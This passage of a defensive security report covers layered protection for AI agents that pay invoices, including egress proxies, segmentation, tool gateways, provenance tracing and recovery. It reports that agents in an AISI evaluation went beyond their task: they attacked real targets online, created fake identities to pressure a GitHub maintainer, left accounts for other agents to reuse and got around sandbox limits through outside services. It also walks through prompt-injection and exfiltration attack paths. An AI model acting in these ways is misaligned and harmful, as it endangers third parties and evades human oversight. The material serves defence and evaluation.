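The reverse shell in attack (c) is an outgoing connection. Many company firewalls would allow it because they mainly block unsolicited incoming connections and let most outgoing traffic through. With default deny, the firewall drops the connection because its destination is not the proxy. If the code tries to connect through the proxy instead, the proxy refuses because the attacker's server isn't on the mail reader's list of allowed destinations. These checks work without recognising the code as malicious. A refused connection is also a good reason to raise an alert, since a mail reader has no reason to contact an unfamiliar server.

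The planted code is still running, though. It can read any emails on the machine and falsify the notes that the mail reader sends to the orchestrator. The attacker has lost the live connection but could have written the code to insert a false account number into those notes, which would turn attack (c) into attack (a).

In attack (b), the supplier ledger leaves through the company's own mail service, which is on the report agent's list of approved destinations because the agent uses it every day to write to the finance lead. The firewall allows the connection to the proxy, and the proxy allows the request because the mail service is approved. A proxy that decrypted the request could compare the recipient with a list or inspect the content for confidential data. But this would repeat the checks on tool calls and messages, and the restriction on destinations would still do nothing to stop the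 attack.

### Segmentation between agents

Segmentation divides a network into zones separated by firewalls, so that an attacker who takes over one machine can't freely connect to the others. The invoice system's four agents form six pairs, but only three of those links are needed, the ones between the orchestrator and each of the other agents. If firewalls block the other three, code planted on the mail reader's machine has no direct route to the accounts agent. It also can't reach the ledger or the bank interface, because only the accounts agent's zone has a route to them.

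Segmentation limits what can connect, but planted text can still travel along the remaining links. For example, the false error message that Triedman and colleagues used travelled only along links the system needs to do its job.

Two agents with no network connection between them can still influence each other through shared memory, for example if the mail reader and the accounts agent use the same store of notes. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify the network's structure, routing rules and shared memory as the factors that decide how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. They suggest that dividing memory, separating privileges and monitoring the pattern of connections may hold up better over time than filtering prompts alone.

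A capable attacker may also find a way between zones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, compromised a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a route for the models to find. The models attacked a whole network, so the test doesn't measure segmentation separately, but it does mean that a company should not assume code on the mail reader's machine will stay there for long.

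### Gateways for tools and agents

A firewall filters connections by address, and an ordinary proxy handles web requests. A tool gateway also parses the protocol that agents use to call tools, such as MCP, so it can read the tool's name and the values in the call. It can hide tools that an agent doesn't need, hold the credentials for each tool server, limit how often an agent calls a tool, and refuse servers that the company hasn't approved. An agent gateway does similar work for messages between agents, for instance over A2A, and can check which agents may delegate to which others.

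Gateways and firewalls depend on each other. A bug or a forgotten setting in an agent's program might let it bypass the gateway and call a tool directly. The firewall stops such calls if it blocks every route to the tools except the one through the gateway. The gateway applies the detailed rules that the firewall lacks.

A gateway does not control tools that run on the agent's own machine. MCP allows an agent's program to start a tool server as a local process and exchange messages with it without using the network, so only the sandbox restricts such a tool. A gateway is also a single point of failure, since agents cannot use the tools behind it while it is down.

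### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in which agents had a sandbox but almost no restriction on outside connections. It happened during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems, but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against misuse for cyberattacks.

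In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the conditions were unusual, so the percentages can't be used to predict what agents would do elsewhere.

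In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

These agents overstepped while trying to finish a hard task, not because an outsider had hijacked them. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but some agents with correct instructions also overstepped. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet.

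On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. However, the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to discover it. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation while it ran.

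None of the agents tried to break out of its virtual machine. They did their damage through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. A default-deny list would have blocked the anonymity network, as well as a file-transfer service that one agent used to contact real people. GitHub is harder to block because an agent may need to download code from it. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have allowed downloads while refusing requests to propose code changes or post messages.

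Models can also gain internet access by accident. The security news site CyberScoop reported on a separate test of OpenAI models on 29 July, run with the security company Irregular. A misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real domain that they mistook for part of the test.

### What AISI changed, and what governments advise

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes. First, it would tighten control of internet access by extending the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges, and by requiring staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Second, it would add monitoring that could flag or block an action during a run. Third, it would reassess how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed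 its task, including checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI calls this the first phase of continuing work. In August it had also committed to auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and was still agreeing the scope of an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

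AISI has since found more reason to assume that models will take unauthorised actions. In simulations it reported on 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did.

Australia published guidance on the same problem on 12 November 2026. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. It covers tests of models' and agents' cyber abilities, especially when an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or when the testers have reduced the model's own safeguards. It recommends four main actions:

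- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly
- rehearse the emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate systems or stop a test
- fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. By that standard, telling AISI's agents what they must not do online would have been worthwhile but not enough. The advice on shutdowns matters because an agent making one request a second would make 3,600 in an hour. An egress proxy makes a shutdown simpler, because an operator can cut off an agent's outside connections by removing one entry from a list.

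For agentic systems in general, ASD (2026) advised organisations in July to isolate agents, strictly control how systems interact and secure communications between agents. ASD's testing guidance expressly excludes agents in everyday use, so it doesn't apply directly to a company using agents to pay invoices.

American agencies issued voluntary guidance in October, after a summer of similar incidents that included the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends technical controls on test environments, monitoring from outside them and rules for when to shut a test down. The guidance also warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost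 entirely on such monitoring in their tests because of the volume of data. A firewall rule avoids the problem of volume because it applies to every connection without anyone reading the agent's output.

### Permitted services that pass data on

A proxy with a list of approved destinations controls which services an agent can reach, but not who receives the data afterwards. A mail service forwards messages to anyone, and shared documents and code-hosting sites let other people read what an agent writes. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) concluded from public records that OpenAI agents had used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox.

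A proxy that checks only a service's name may be unable to distinguish between two customers of that service, so an agent might send data to an attacker's account on a service the company also uses. Under a narrower rule, the proxy removes any credential in the request and inserts the company's own, so the data goes to the company's account. This doesn't help with email, because the company's own account can write to anyone.

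Services that agents can write to also let them communicate with one another. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Firewalls between the test machines would not have prevented this, because the agents communicated through an external site that all of them could reach. The American guidance tells testers to search their environments for this kind of unauthorised communication, and for anything an agent may have left behind for later use.

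### Flaws in the isolation software

Containers, virtual machines, firewalls and proxies are all programs, and any of them may have a flaw that lets an attacker through. A flaw in a shared kernel is especially serious because it can expose every container on the machine. If the mail reader and the accounts agent ran in separate containers on one computer, planted code could exploit such a flaw to reach the accounts agent without crossing any firewall between zones. The mail reader is the agent that opens strangers' files, so the company can reduce this risk by running it on separate hardware.

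The test with Irregular showed that setup mistakes can have the same effect as software flaws. A second barrier outside the sandbox, such as a firewall on another machine, helps with both. If the sandbox fails, the attacker can still connect only to the proxy.

### Work lost when access is cut

Agents often need connections that these rules forbid. If a supplier sends a download link instead of an attachment, the mail reader can't fetch the invoice. Automatically adding the link's address to the list would let any sender choose a permitted destination. NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve each connection that would break the isolation rules. That suits occasional exceptions, but people who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit, as Yan's experiment suggests.

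The company could instead give web access to a separate agent that handles nothing confidential. This agent would download the invoice in its own sandbox, which has no connection to the ledger or the bank, and pass on the file. Code planted in the file could reach the internet from the sandbox, but would have no confidential data to send. The file would still be untrusted when the mail reader opened it.

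Cutting off network access can defeat the purpose of testing a model. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* points out that agents without connectivity may never display the abilities that researchers need to find before a model's release. AISI needed access partly so that its agents could download tools. A proxy that offers only approved software packages could meet that need without opening the rest of the internet, but it would not reproduce the conditions of a human attacker, who can go anywhere online.

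## Tracing an action back to its causes

Suppose a supplier complains on Friday that it never received its 4,200 euros. The bank's records show that the accounts agent ordered the transfer on Tuesday to an account the supplier has never used. The finance lead has to find out where that account number came from and what else the same source has affected. For this purpose, the fifth layer of defence keeps a causal trace, a record that links each action to the inputs, messages and delegations that led to it.

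### Traces and spans

Agent developers have adopted the methods engineers use to trace requests through large web services. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It includes the operation's start and end times and the identifier of the parent span, which records the operation that started this one. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task. Every span except the first has a parent, so software can draw the trace as a tree.

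If the agents run on different machines, they need a shared identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, puts it in a header called traceparent. The header contains a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the caller's span and a set of flags. It would travel through the invoice system like this:

1. The orchestrator's tracing software picks a random trace identifier and sends it to the accounts agent along with the identifier of the orchestrator's current span.
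2. The accounts agent's software keeps the trace identifier, starts a new span and records the orchestrator's span as its parent.
3. When the accounts agent calls the bank interface, its software sends the same trace identifier but replaces the span identifier with its own.
4. Each program sends its spans to a central store, which uses the identifiers to assemble the tree.

The standard covers web requests. For tool calls, Model Context Protocol has adopted a rule that puts the same values in a message field called "_meta". According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's Ruby toolkit passes the values through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to their tracing software.

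Traces break easily. A program that receives a header it can't read starts a new trace, and some services restart traces to protect privacy. Many companies also record only a sample of their traces, because recording everything is expensive. If the invoice company kept one trace in 100 at random, it would have a 1% chance of keeping the trace of Tuesday's payment. If the payment depended on something in an earlier trace, the company would have a one in 10,000 chance of keeping both.

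The header isn't signed either, so a trace identifier is useful for sorting records but doesn't prove who sent a request. W3C warns that an attacker can send forged trace identifiers that clash with real ones and make the monitoring data unusable.

### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for collecting traces. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to what agents do, so records from different products can be compared. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, among other operations. A span can include the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation's identifier, the number of tokens and the type of any error. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), planning and memory operations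 now have their own spans too.

Recording the text of instructions and messages is "opt-in", meaning somebody has to turn it on. By default, a trace could show that the mail reader ran on Monday and how many tokens it processed, but not the account number it read.

The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang, who writes for the vendor TrueFoundry, found no official release there as of 21 August. Support also varies between products, since someone has to add tracing to each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that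 Anthropic added trace export to its platform in October.

A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. To trace planning and local tools, the company also needs tracing software inside each agent.

### Two call trees for one payment

Suppose attack (a) took two days, as in Girrens and Wang's version. The mail reader saved the false payment details in shared memory on Monday, and the orchestrator acted on that note on Tuesday. The tracing software would draw two trees:

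```
Monday, trace 1
Orchestrator checks for new mail
└─ Mail reader
   ├─ Opens the invoice
   └─ Saves a note in shared memory

Tuesday, trace 2
Orchestrator starts the payment run
├─ Reads the note from shared memory
└─ Accounts agent
   └─ Orders the transfer
```

Following the parent links up from the transfer in the second tree leads to the accounts agent and then to the payment run, both of which worked as intended. The memory read is on a separate branch, and the invoice is in another trace with a different identifier. The tree doesn't connect either of them to the transfer, because a parent link shows which operation started another, not the data that operation used.

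A developer can link spans in different traces. For that to work here, the memory store would have to keep the identifier of Monday's span with the note.

### The provenance graph for the false invoice

A provenance graph includes these missing connections. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines the graph's nodes as pieces of information and operations, and its links as the relationships between them. Three kinds of link are enough to explain attack (a). A data link means that content from one item went into another. A control link means that something influenced whether an action took place or which action was chosen. A delegation link means that one agent gave another a task and the authority to do it.

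| From | To | Link | What it carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoice | Note in shared memory | Data | Account number and amount |
| Note in shared memory | Orchestrator's decision to pay | Control | The fact that an invoice was due |
| Standing instruction | Orchestrator's decision to pay | Control | The rule to pay approved invoices under 5,000 euros |
| Note in shared memory | Orchestrator's request | Data | Account number and amount |
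| Orchestrator | Accounts agent | Delegation | The task and a token for one payment |
| Orchestrator's request | Transfer order | Data | Account number and amount |

The finance lead finds the source of the account number by following the data links back from the transfer order to the request, the note and the invoice. The fault is that the supplier ledger isn't on that path. The delegation link shows that the orchestrator was entitled to order a payment, so stricter tokens would help only if they also specified the payee.

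Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that influences an action and information that supports it. A false note can cause a payment without being a good reason for it. Here the invoice determined the payee, but only the ledger could have justified that choice.

A link in the graph is exact when ordinary software copies a value, but less certain when a model writes a message. The graph must then either link the message to everything in the model's context or rely on an estimate such as NeuroTaint's. Unlike cautious labels, extra links don't block any work, but they give the investigator more to check.

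Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested how much better records help. They identify eight points where an agent's data moves or changes, including reading a tool result, saving a memory, summarising a conversation and delegating a task. At each point, the program around the model records identifiers and labels for what went in and what came out. The researchers ran 240 tasks and put a fault in half of them, such as a planted instruction with a fake source or an approval that an agent used twice. They then tried to trace each fault back to its first step:

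| Records available | Correct step found, out of 120 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| Spans in the style of OpenTelemetry | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Full records | 98.3% |

The researchers chose both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so 98.3% is a best case. The fall to 48.3% without the links is more informative because it shows how much the tracing depends on them. Each record took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds to make, depending on its type, and used about 524 bytes of storage.

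### A log that reveals tampering

An attacker who can edit the log can hide the cause of a payment. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each event a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ event n)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. The symbol ‖ joins the two parts end to end.

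Suppose the log has 60 events, and event 41 is the mail reader saving its note. If someone changes the account number in event 41, its fingerprint changes, and so do the 19 after it. The last fingerprint, h(60), no longer matches the copy that the company stored elsewhere.

Without that outside copy, someone who controls the log can alter event 41 and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last ten events and leave a shorter but valid chain. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish fingerprints of batches of events on a public ledger. In tests with artificial data, it detected edits, deletions, changes of order and conflicting versions of the history. It added about 48 microseconds per event. Wang and colleagues found little mention of such protection in the works they surveyed, so few agent systems seem to offer it.

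The chain proves only that nobody has changed the recorded events since the company stored the copy. It can't prove that a record was accurate when the program wrote it, that the log is complete, or that one event caused the next. In attack (c), for example, planted code on the mail reader's machine could log a false account of what it did, and the chain would preserve that account.

Records from other machines help with the first two problems. In attack (d), a thief uses the accounts agent's token from elsewhere, so the payment appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log. Comparing the two would reveal the attack, so the proxy and the enforcement point should keep their own logs, out of the agents' reach.

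Planted text can also include a false statement about its source. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims in the text about its origin.

### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A provenance graph shows what could have influenced a payment. To test whether something did, the company can run the agents again with that one thing changed:

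1. Restore the messages, files and shared memory to their state just before the orchestrator read the note, and replace the bank with a simulation.
2. Run the agents several times from there without changing anything.
3. Run them the same number of times with the account number in the note replaced by the one in the ledger.
4. Compare how often the money goes to the attacker.

effect = share of unchanged runs that pay the attacker − share of edited runs that do

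For attack (a), changing only the account number on the invoice tests whether the invoice determined the payee. Deleting the whole invoice would be a poor test, because without an invoice even a legitimate payment would not be made. In attack (b), where the suspected cause is a planted request, the company could remove only that message or sentence.

The rerun needs repeating because a model's output is partly random. Suppose an agent would leak the ledger in 60% of runs, with or without the suspected message. A single rerun without the message would have a 40% chance of showing no leak, in which case the company would wrongly blame the message. The chance of five reruns all showing no leak is only about 1% (0.4⁵).

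*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often failed runs recover by themselves. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds. The researchers restored a failed run, replaced one action and let the agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from its original action. When they picked the step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. In one case, a model's proposed correction failed in all five reruns, while the original action succeeded in three.

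Restoring an earlier state is easier in a simulation. Canale and Soulis could check that every recorded result was reproduced byte for byte before they changed anything. A company can't reset a bank's systems or a supplier's website to an earlier state. It can replay recorded responses, but it has none for actions the agent didn't take the first time. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the accuracy of a reconstruction separately from the accuracy of the diagnosis.

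Another problem with long reruns is that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes. The paper's system edits what the model sees at a single decision instead of rerunning the whole task.

An event can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a second email contained the same false account number, correcting either email alone might change nothing, so both could appear harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such cases with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. Its validation so far uses artificial examples with known causes.

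### Finding the responsible agent and step

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried giving the log to a model and asking it to identify the mistake. Who&When (2025) was an early benchmark for this. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o, each labelled with the decisive error. The best of the first three methods tested found the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

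*ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause more precisely than earlier work, as the earliest step whose correction would make the rerun succeed. This can differ from the step where the damage becomes visible. In attack (a), the transfer is the last step, but the first chance to prevent it came when the mail reader saved an unverified account number.

Some methods look for the cause of a failure without rerunning the system. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model predicts whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure. This takes less compute than a rerun, but the prediction isn't tested by running the system with the repaired step.

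Blaming a single step may also be too simple. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model to draw a causal error graph, which shows how one error led to another and finally to the failure. (They are not the team that surveyed the eight attack paths.) The graph separates errors that contributed to the failure from anomalies, such as repeated tool calls, that did not.

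The researchers tested this on 100 failed runs from web research, customer service and programming tasks. For each run, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a reference graph, which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then criticised and revised until neither raised further objections. Eight experts also annotated the runs. The models' graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 for agreement with the experts' graphs.

The best system scored 51.6 when approximate matches counted and 20.5 when they didn't. On exact links from one error to the next, it scored 2.0. The system used Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that drafted the reference graphs, which may have raised its scores.

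A small follow-up test also shows why the benefit of a diagnosis should be measured against a placebo. Of 36 failed customer service tasks, 28 succeeded on a second attempt with a note containing no diagnosis, and 33 succeeded with a note that named the failure.

| Test | Failed runs | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | The step that experts chose | 14.2% in the first tests |
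| Causal error graphs, Yang and colleagues | 100 | A graph that two models agreed on | 51.6 or 20.5 out of 100 |
| Repair by replay, Canale and Soulis | 62 | A correction that works in reruns | 51.3 percentage points above the placebo |

Benchmark labels can make a method look better than it is. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time on some benchmarks. When they forced one strong model to correct the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. Their ranking of 13 models is uncertain, because no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

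All three tests involve ordinary mistakes, and the investigator knows from the start that the run failed. Attack (a), however, looks like a success until the supplier complains. The tests also don't cover text that an attacker might plant to mislead the model that later reads the log.

### Unrecorded channels and stated reasons

A graph can only include links that some program recorded, so an unrecorded influence looks the same as no influence. A log of messages inside AISI's test system, for example, would not have linked the agents that communicated through GitHub. Shah and Kathrotia consider such side channels an unsolved problem, along with attackers who flood the log with so many events that it loses some of them.

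An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a record of what it read and did. The Agent Identity Protocol requires each agent to state a reason when it delegates, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. But a model can misreport what it read or why it acted, and a hijacked one can write whatever the attacker wants. After attack (a), the orchestrator might truthfully explain that it paid an approved invoice, without mentioning where the account number came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the program around the model write every record. The stated reason is still worth keeping as a clue that the investigator can test by replay.

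### Logs full of confidential data

The records that make an investigation possible can also leak data. If the company turns on full message recording, its log will contain copies of the supplier ledger, and anyone who can read the log can bypass the ledger's permissions. OpenTelemetry sensibly omits message text by default, and the W3C forbids personal data in trace headers.

As a compromise, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the ordinary log hold only keyed fingerprints of fixed identifiers, made with HMAC, the function that macaroons also use. Full text would go in a separate encrypted store that few people can open. An investigator could tell from the fingerprints that the same record went into two messages, but would need the encrypted store to read it.

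The company also has to decide how long to keep each type of record. If it deletes messages after 30 days but keeps shared memory for a year, it will eventually have notes in memory that nobody can trace to a source. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original messages for as long as any memory derived from them exists, but this may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

### Alerts during a run

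Tracing can also trigger alerts while the agents are working. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a payee's account number has a data link to an email but none to the ledger. Broader rules tend to cause more false alarms. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general rules about the order of events caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and times.

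Canale and Soulis tested models as live supervisors. The supervisor received the run so far before each irreversible action and could replace only one such action per run. It wasn't told whether the run would fail. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate of 62 failing runs by 45.5 percentage points and intervened needlessly in two of 25 successful ones. GPT-6 Luna intervened needlessly in eight of the 25.

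A model can be good at explaining failures without being as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed completed runs, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised runs live. As a live supervisor, it often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. Each run needed about 17 separate checks by the supervisor, even though the agents faced no attacker.

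An alert can't stop a transfer that has already happened, and AISI's alert came as much as three days after its agents began to misbehave. Someone also has to act on the alert, and in one of OpenAI's incidents nobody did. For payments, the safest arrangement is to hold the payment until someone has dealt with the alert, much as taint labels block a call before it runs.

### Recovering from a compromise

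Correcting one payment doesn't remove the false account number from the system. The note is still in shared memory, and other agents may have copied it. To clean up, the company follows the provenance graph forwards from the fraudulent invoice:

1. It pauses the affected agents, stops issuing them new tokens and saves a copy of the logs.
2. It lists everything that the invoice reached through data, control or delegation links, including notes, summaries, messages, tokens and sub-agents.
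3. It revokes the listed tokens and any tokens derived from them, and stops the listed sub-agents.
4. It removes the affected notes and rebuilds summaries from their unaffected sources.
5. It restores the agents to a point before they read the invoice and checks by replay that they no longer use the false number.

Restarting the agents without these steps may achieve nothing, because they will read the same note again. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which agents that simply tried again repeated the same errors.

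Summaries are the hardest part to clean. Memory systems often merge several notes into one. A study cited by Shah and Kathrotia tested 49 combinations of memory system and model, and in 48 of them the merged note lost the limits on how agents could use the original information. If the links to the sources are also lost, the forward search stops at the merged note, and the company may have to discard everything written after Monday.

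Some traces of an attack survive outside the agent's files. A model server can save computing time by keeping its internal results for text it has already processed. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers rolled back a conversation but kept these stored results. The stored results changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding them fixed every case.

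A rollback cannot recover the 4,200 euros, so the company has to ask the bank to recall the transfer. The forward search may also find other payments scheduled for the same account, which the company can still stop.

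## What each layer stops and what it misses

A bank may be unable to reverse a fraudulent transfer, and a supplier ledger can't be made private again once a stranger has read it, so the company needs to know which layers would stop each of the four attacks in time. The table shows what each layer would stop on its own, if set up as the earlier sections recommend.

| Layer | (a) False bank details | (b) Ledger mailed to an outsider | (c) Planted code opens a connection | (d) Copied token used elsewhere |
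|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Missed | Missed | Missed | Prevented if the bank interface requires proof of the agent's private key |
| Permissions | Prevented if the payee must be on a verified list | Prevented if the mail tool accepts only approved recipients | Missed | Prevented if the token works only with the agent's key |
| Data flow | Prevented if the payee must come from the ledger | Prevented if the ledger's label survives every hand-over | Missed | Missed |
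| Network | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Prevented if only the proxy holds the bank credential |
| Tracing | Detected afterwards | Detected afterwards | Detected afterwards, from the firewall's log | Detected afterwards, from the bank's records |

### The cells that decide each outcome

The permissions result for attack (a) depends on Mellafe Zuvic's distinction between access to a payment tool and permission for a particular payment. If the policy only listed which tools an agent can use, the permissions cell would change to "missed".

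The network layer misses attack (b) because the ledger leaves through the company's own mail service. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes the same limit for agents in a sandbox. If an agent is allowed to read a private file and call a cloud model, it can send the file's contents to the model without the sandbox blocking either step.

Data-flow control stops attack (b) only if labels pass from agent to agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows what happens when they don't, using three agents that each ran CaMeL, the system that plans before it reads outside text. A user asked the agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but text planted in the applicant database contained a request to email a copy. The orchestrator followed its plan, which was to include the summary in its instructions to the notification agent, and the summary contained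 the planted request. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as the user's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The fix sends instructions and data separately, and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the fix. But without any defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show how much protection the fix would add to a system built on GPT-5.5. The researchers also set no rules for the values in tool calls, so the result doesn't cover false data like that in attack (a).

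Only the network layer prevents attack (c), and it blocks the connection without stopping the planted code.

Three layers can stop attack (d) because each requires a secret that the thief lacks. The company's own checks on tool calls don't help, because the thief contacts the bank directly. If the thief also has the agent's private key, the only remaining protection is the token's narrow limits.

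Identity checks miss attacks (a) and (b) because every agent involved is genuine. Signing the messages would not change this. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested requests that cited a genuinely signed record, and four OpenAI models tried to carry them out in 62% to 100% of trials. A check outside the models blocked the action when the agent that signed the record could not also issue permission tokens.

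### Removing one layer at a time

Suppose the company has all five layers, with every condition in the table met, and drops one of them:

- **Identity.** Attack (d) returns in a new form. The agents go back to a shared key, and a thief who copies it can request fresh tokens tied to the thief's own key. The proxy can't tell the agents apart either, so the mail reader could reach every destination on a shared list, including the bank.
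- **Permissions.** None of the four attacks returns as long as the data-flow rules and the bank's identity check remain. But nothing limits the amount any more, so a real supplier could inflate an invoice to 50,000 euros.
- **Data flow.** Attack (a) still fails because the payee isn't on the verified list. Attack (b) returns if the report agent has to write to outsiders. If it writes only to the finance lead, a list of approved recipients is enough.
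- **Network.** Attack (c) returns in full.
- **Tracing.** No attack returns, but after any new fraud the company can't find the source of the false data or the other places it reached.

These answers depend on what the company removes when it drops a layer. A taint label doesn't block anything by itself, and the enforcement point that acts on it may also apply the permission rules. If the company removed the enforcement point along with those rules, attacks (a) and (b) would both work again.

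In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that checks tool calls in several stages and sends borderline cases to a classifier. Using 25,000 prompts, they found that switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the borderline cases.

They then left the classifier in place but fixed its answer in advance. The answer changed the outcome in at most 152 cases, all of them attacks, because the gateway blocked the other borderline cases whatever the classifier decided. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference. The researchers also reviewed 19 layered defences. The teams behind 16 of them had measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it, but only one team fully stated what happened to the removed part's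 inputs.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, removed parts of their system to test proof of origin separately from permission. Their four agents handled 60 tasks on an email database, 24 of them unsafe. The last agent acted only if an approval carried a signed token for that task and a separate policy allowed the action. The attacker controlled the agent that reviewed requests and also held the signing key.

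Every unsafe action went ahead with the token check alone, as it did with no checks, but none went ahead with the policy check alone. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They did not measure what the token adds against an attacker without the key, which is the threat signatures are designed for. The policy also could not be wrong in this test, because it came from the same labels the researchers used for scoring. The unsafe actions still failed when the researchers ran both checks with a hand-written list of permitted actions instead.

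A second experiment by the same team shows that a layer can be useful without stopping any attack. A forged approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even without the token and policy checks. But with those checks on, the forgery made the reviewing agent so cautious that it blocked 49% of the safe tasks. A filter that removed the forged claim before the review cut that share to 7%.

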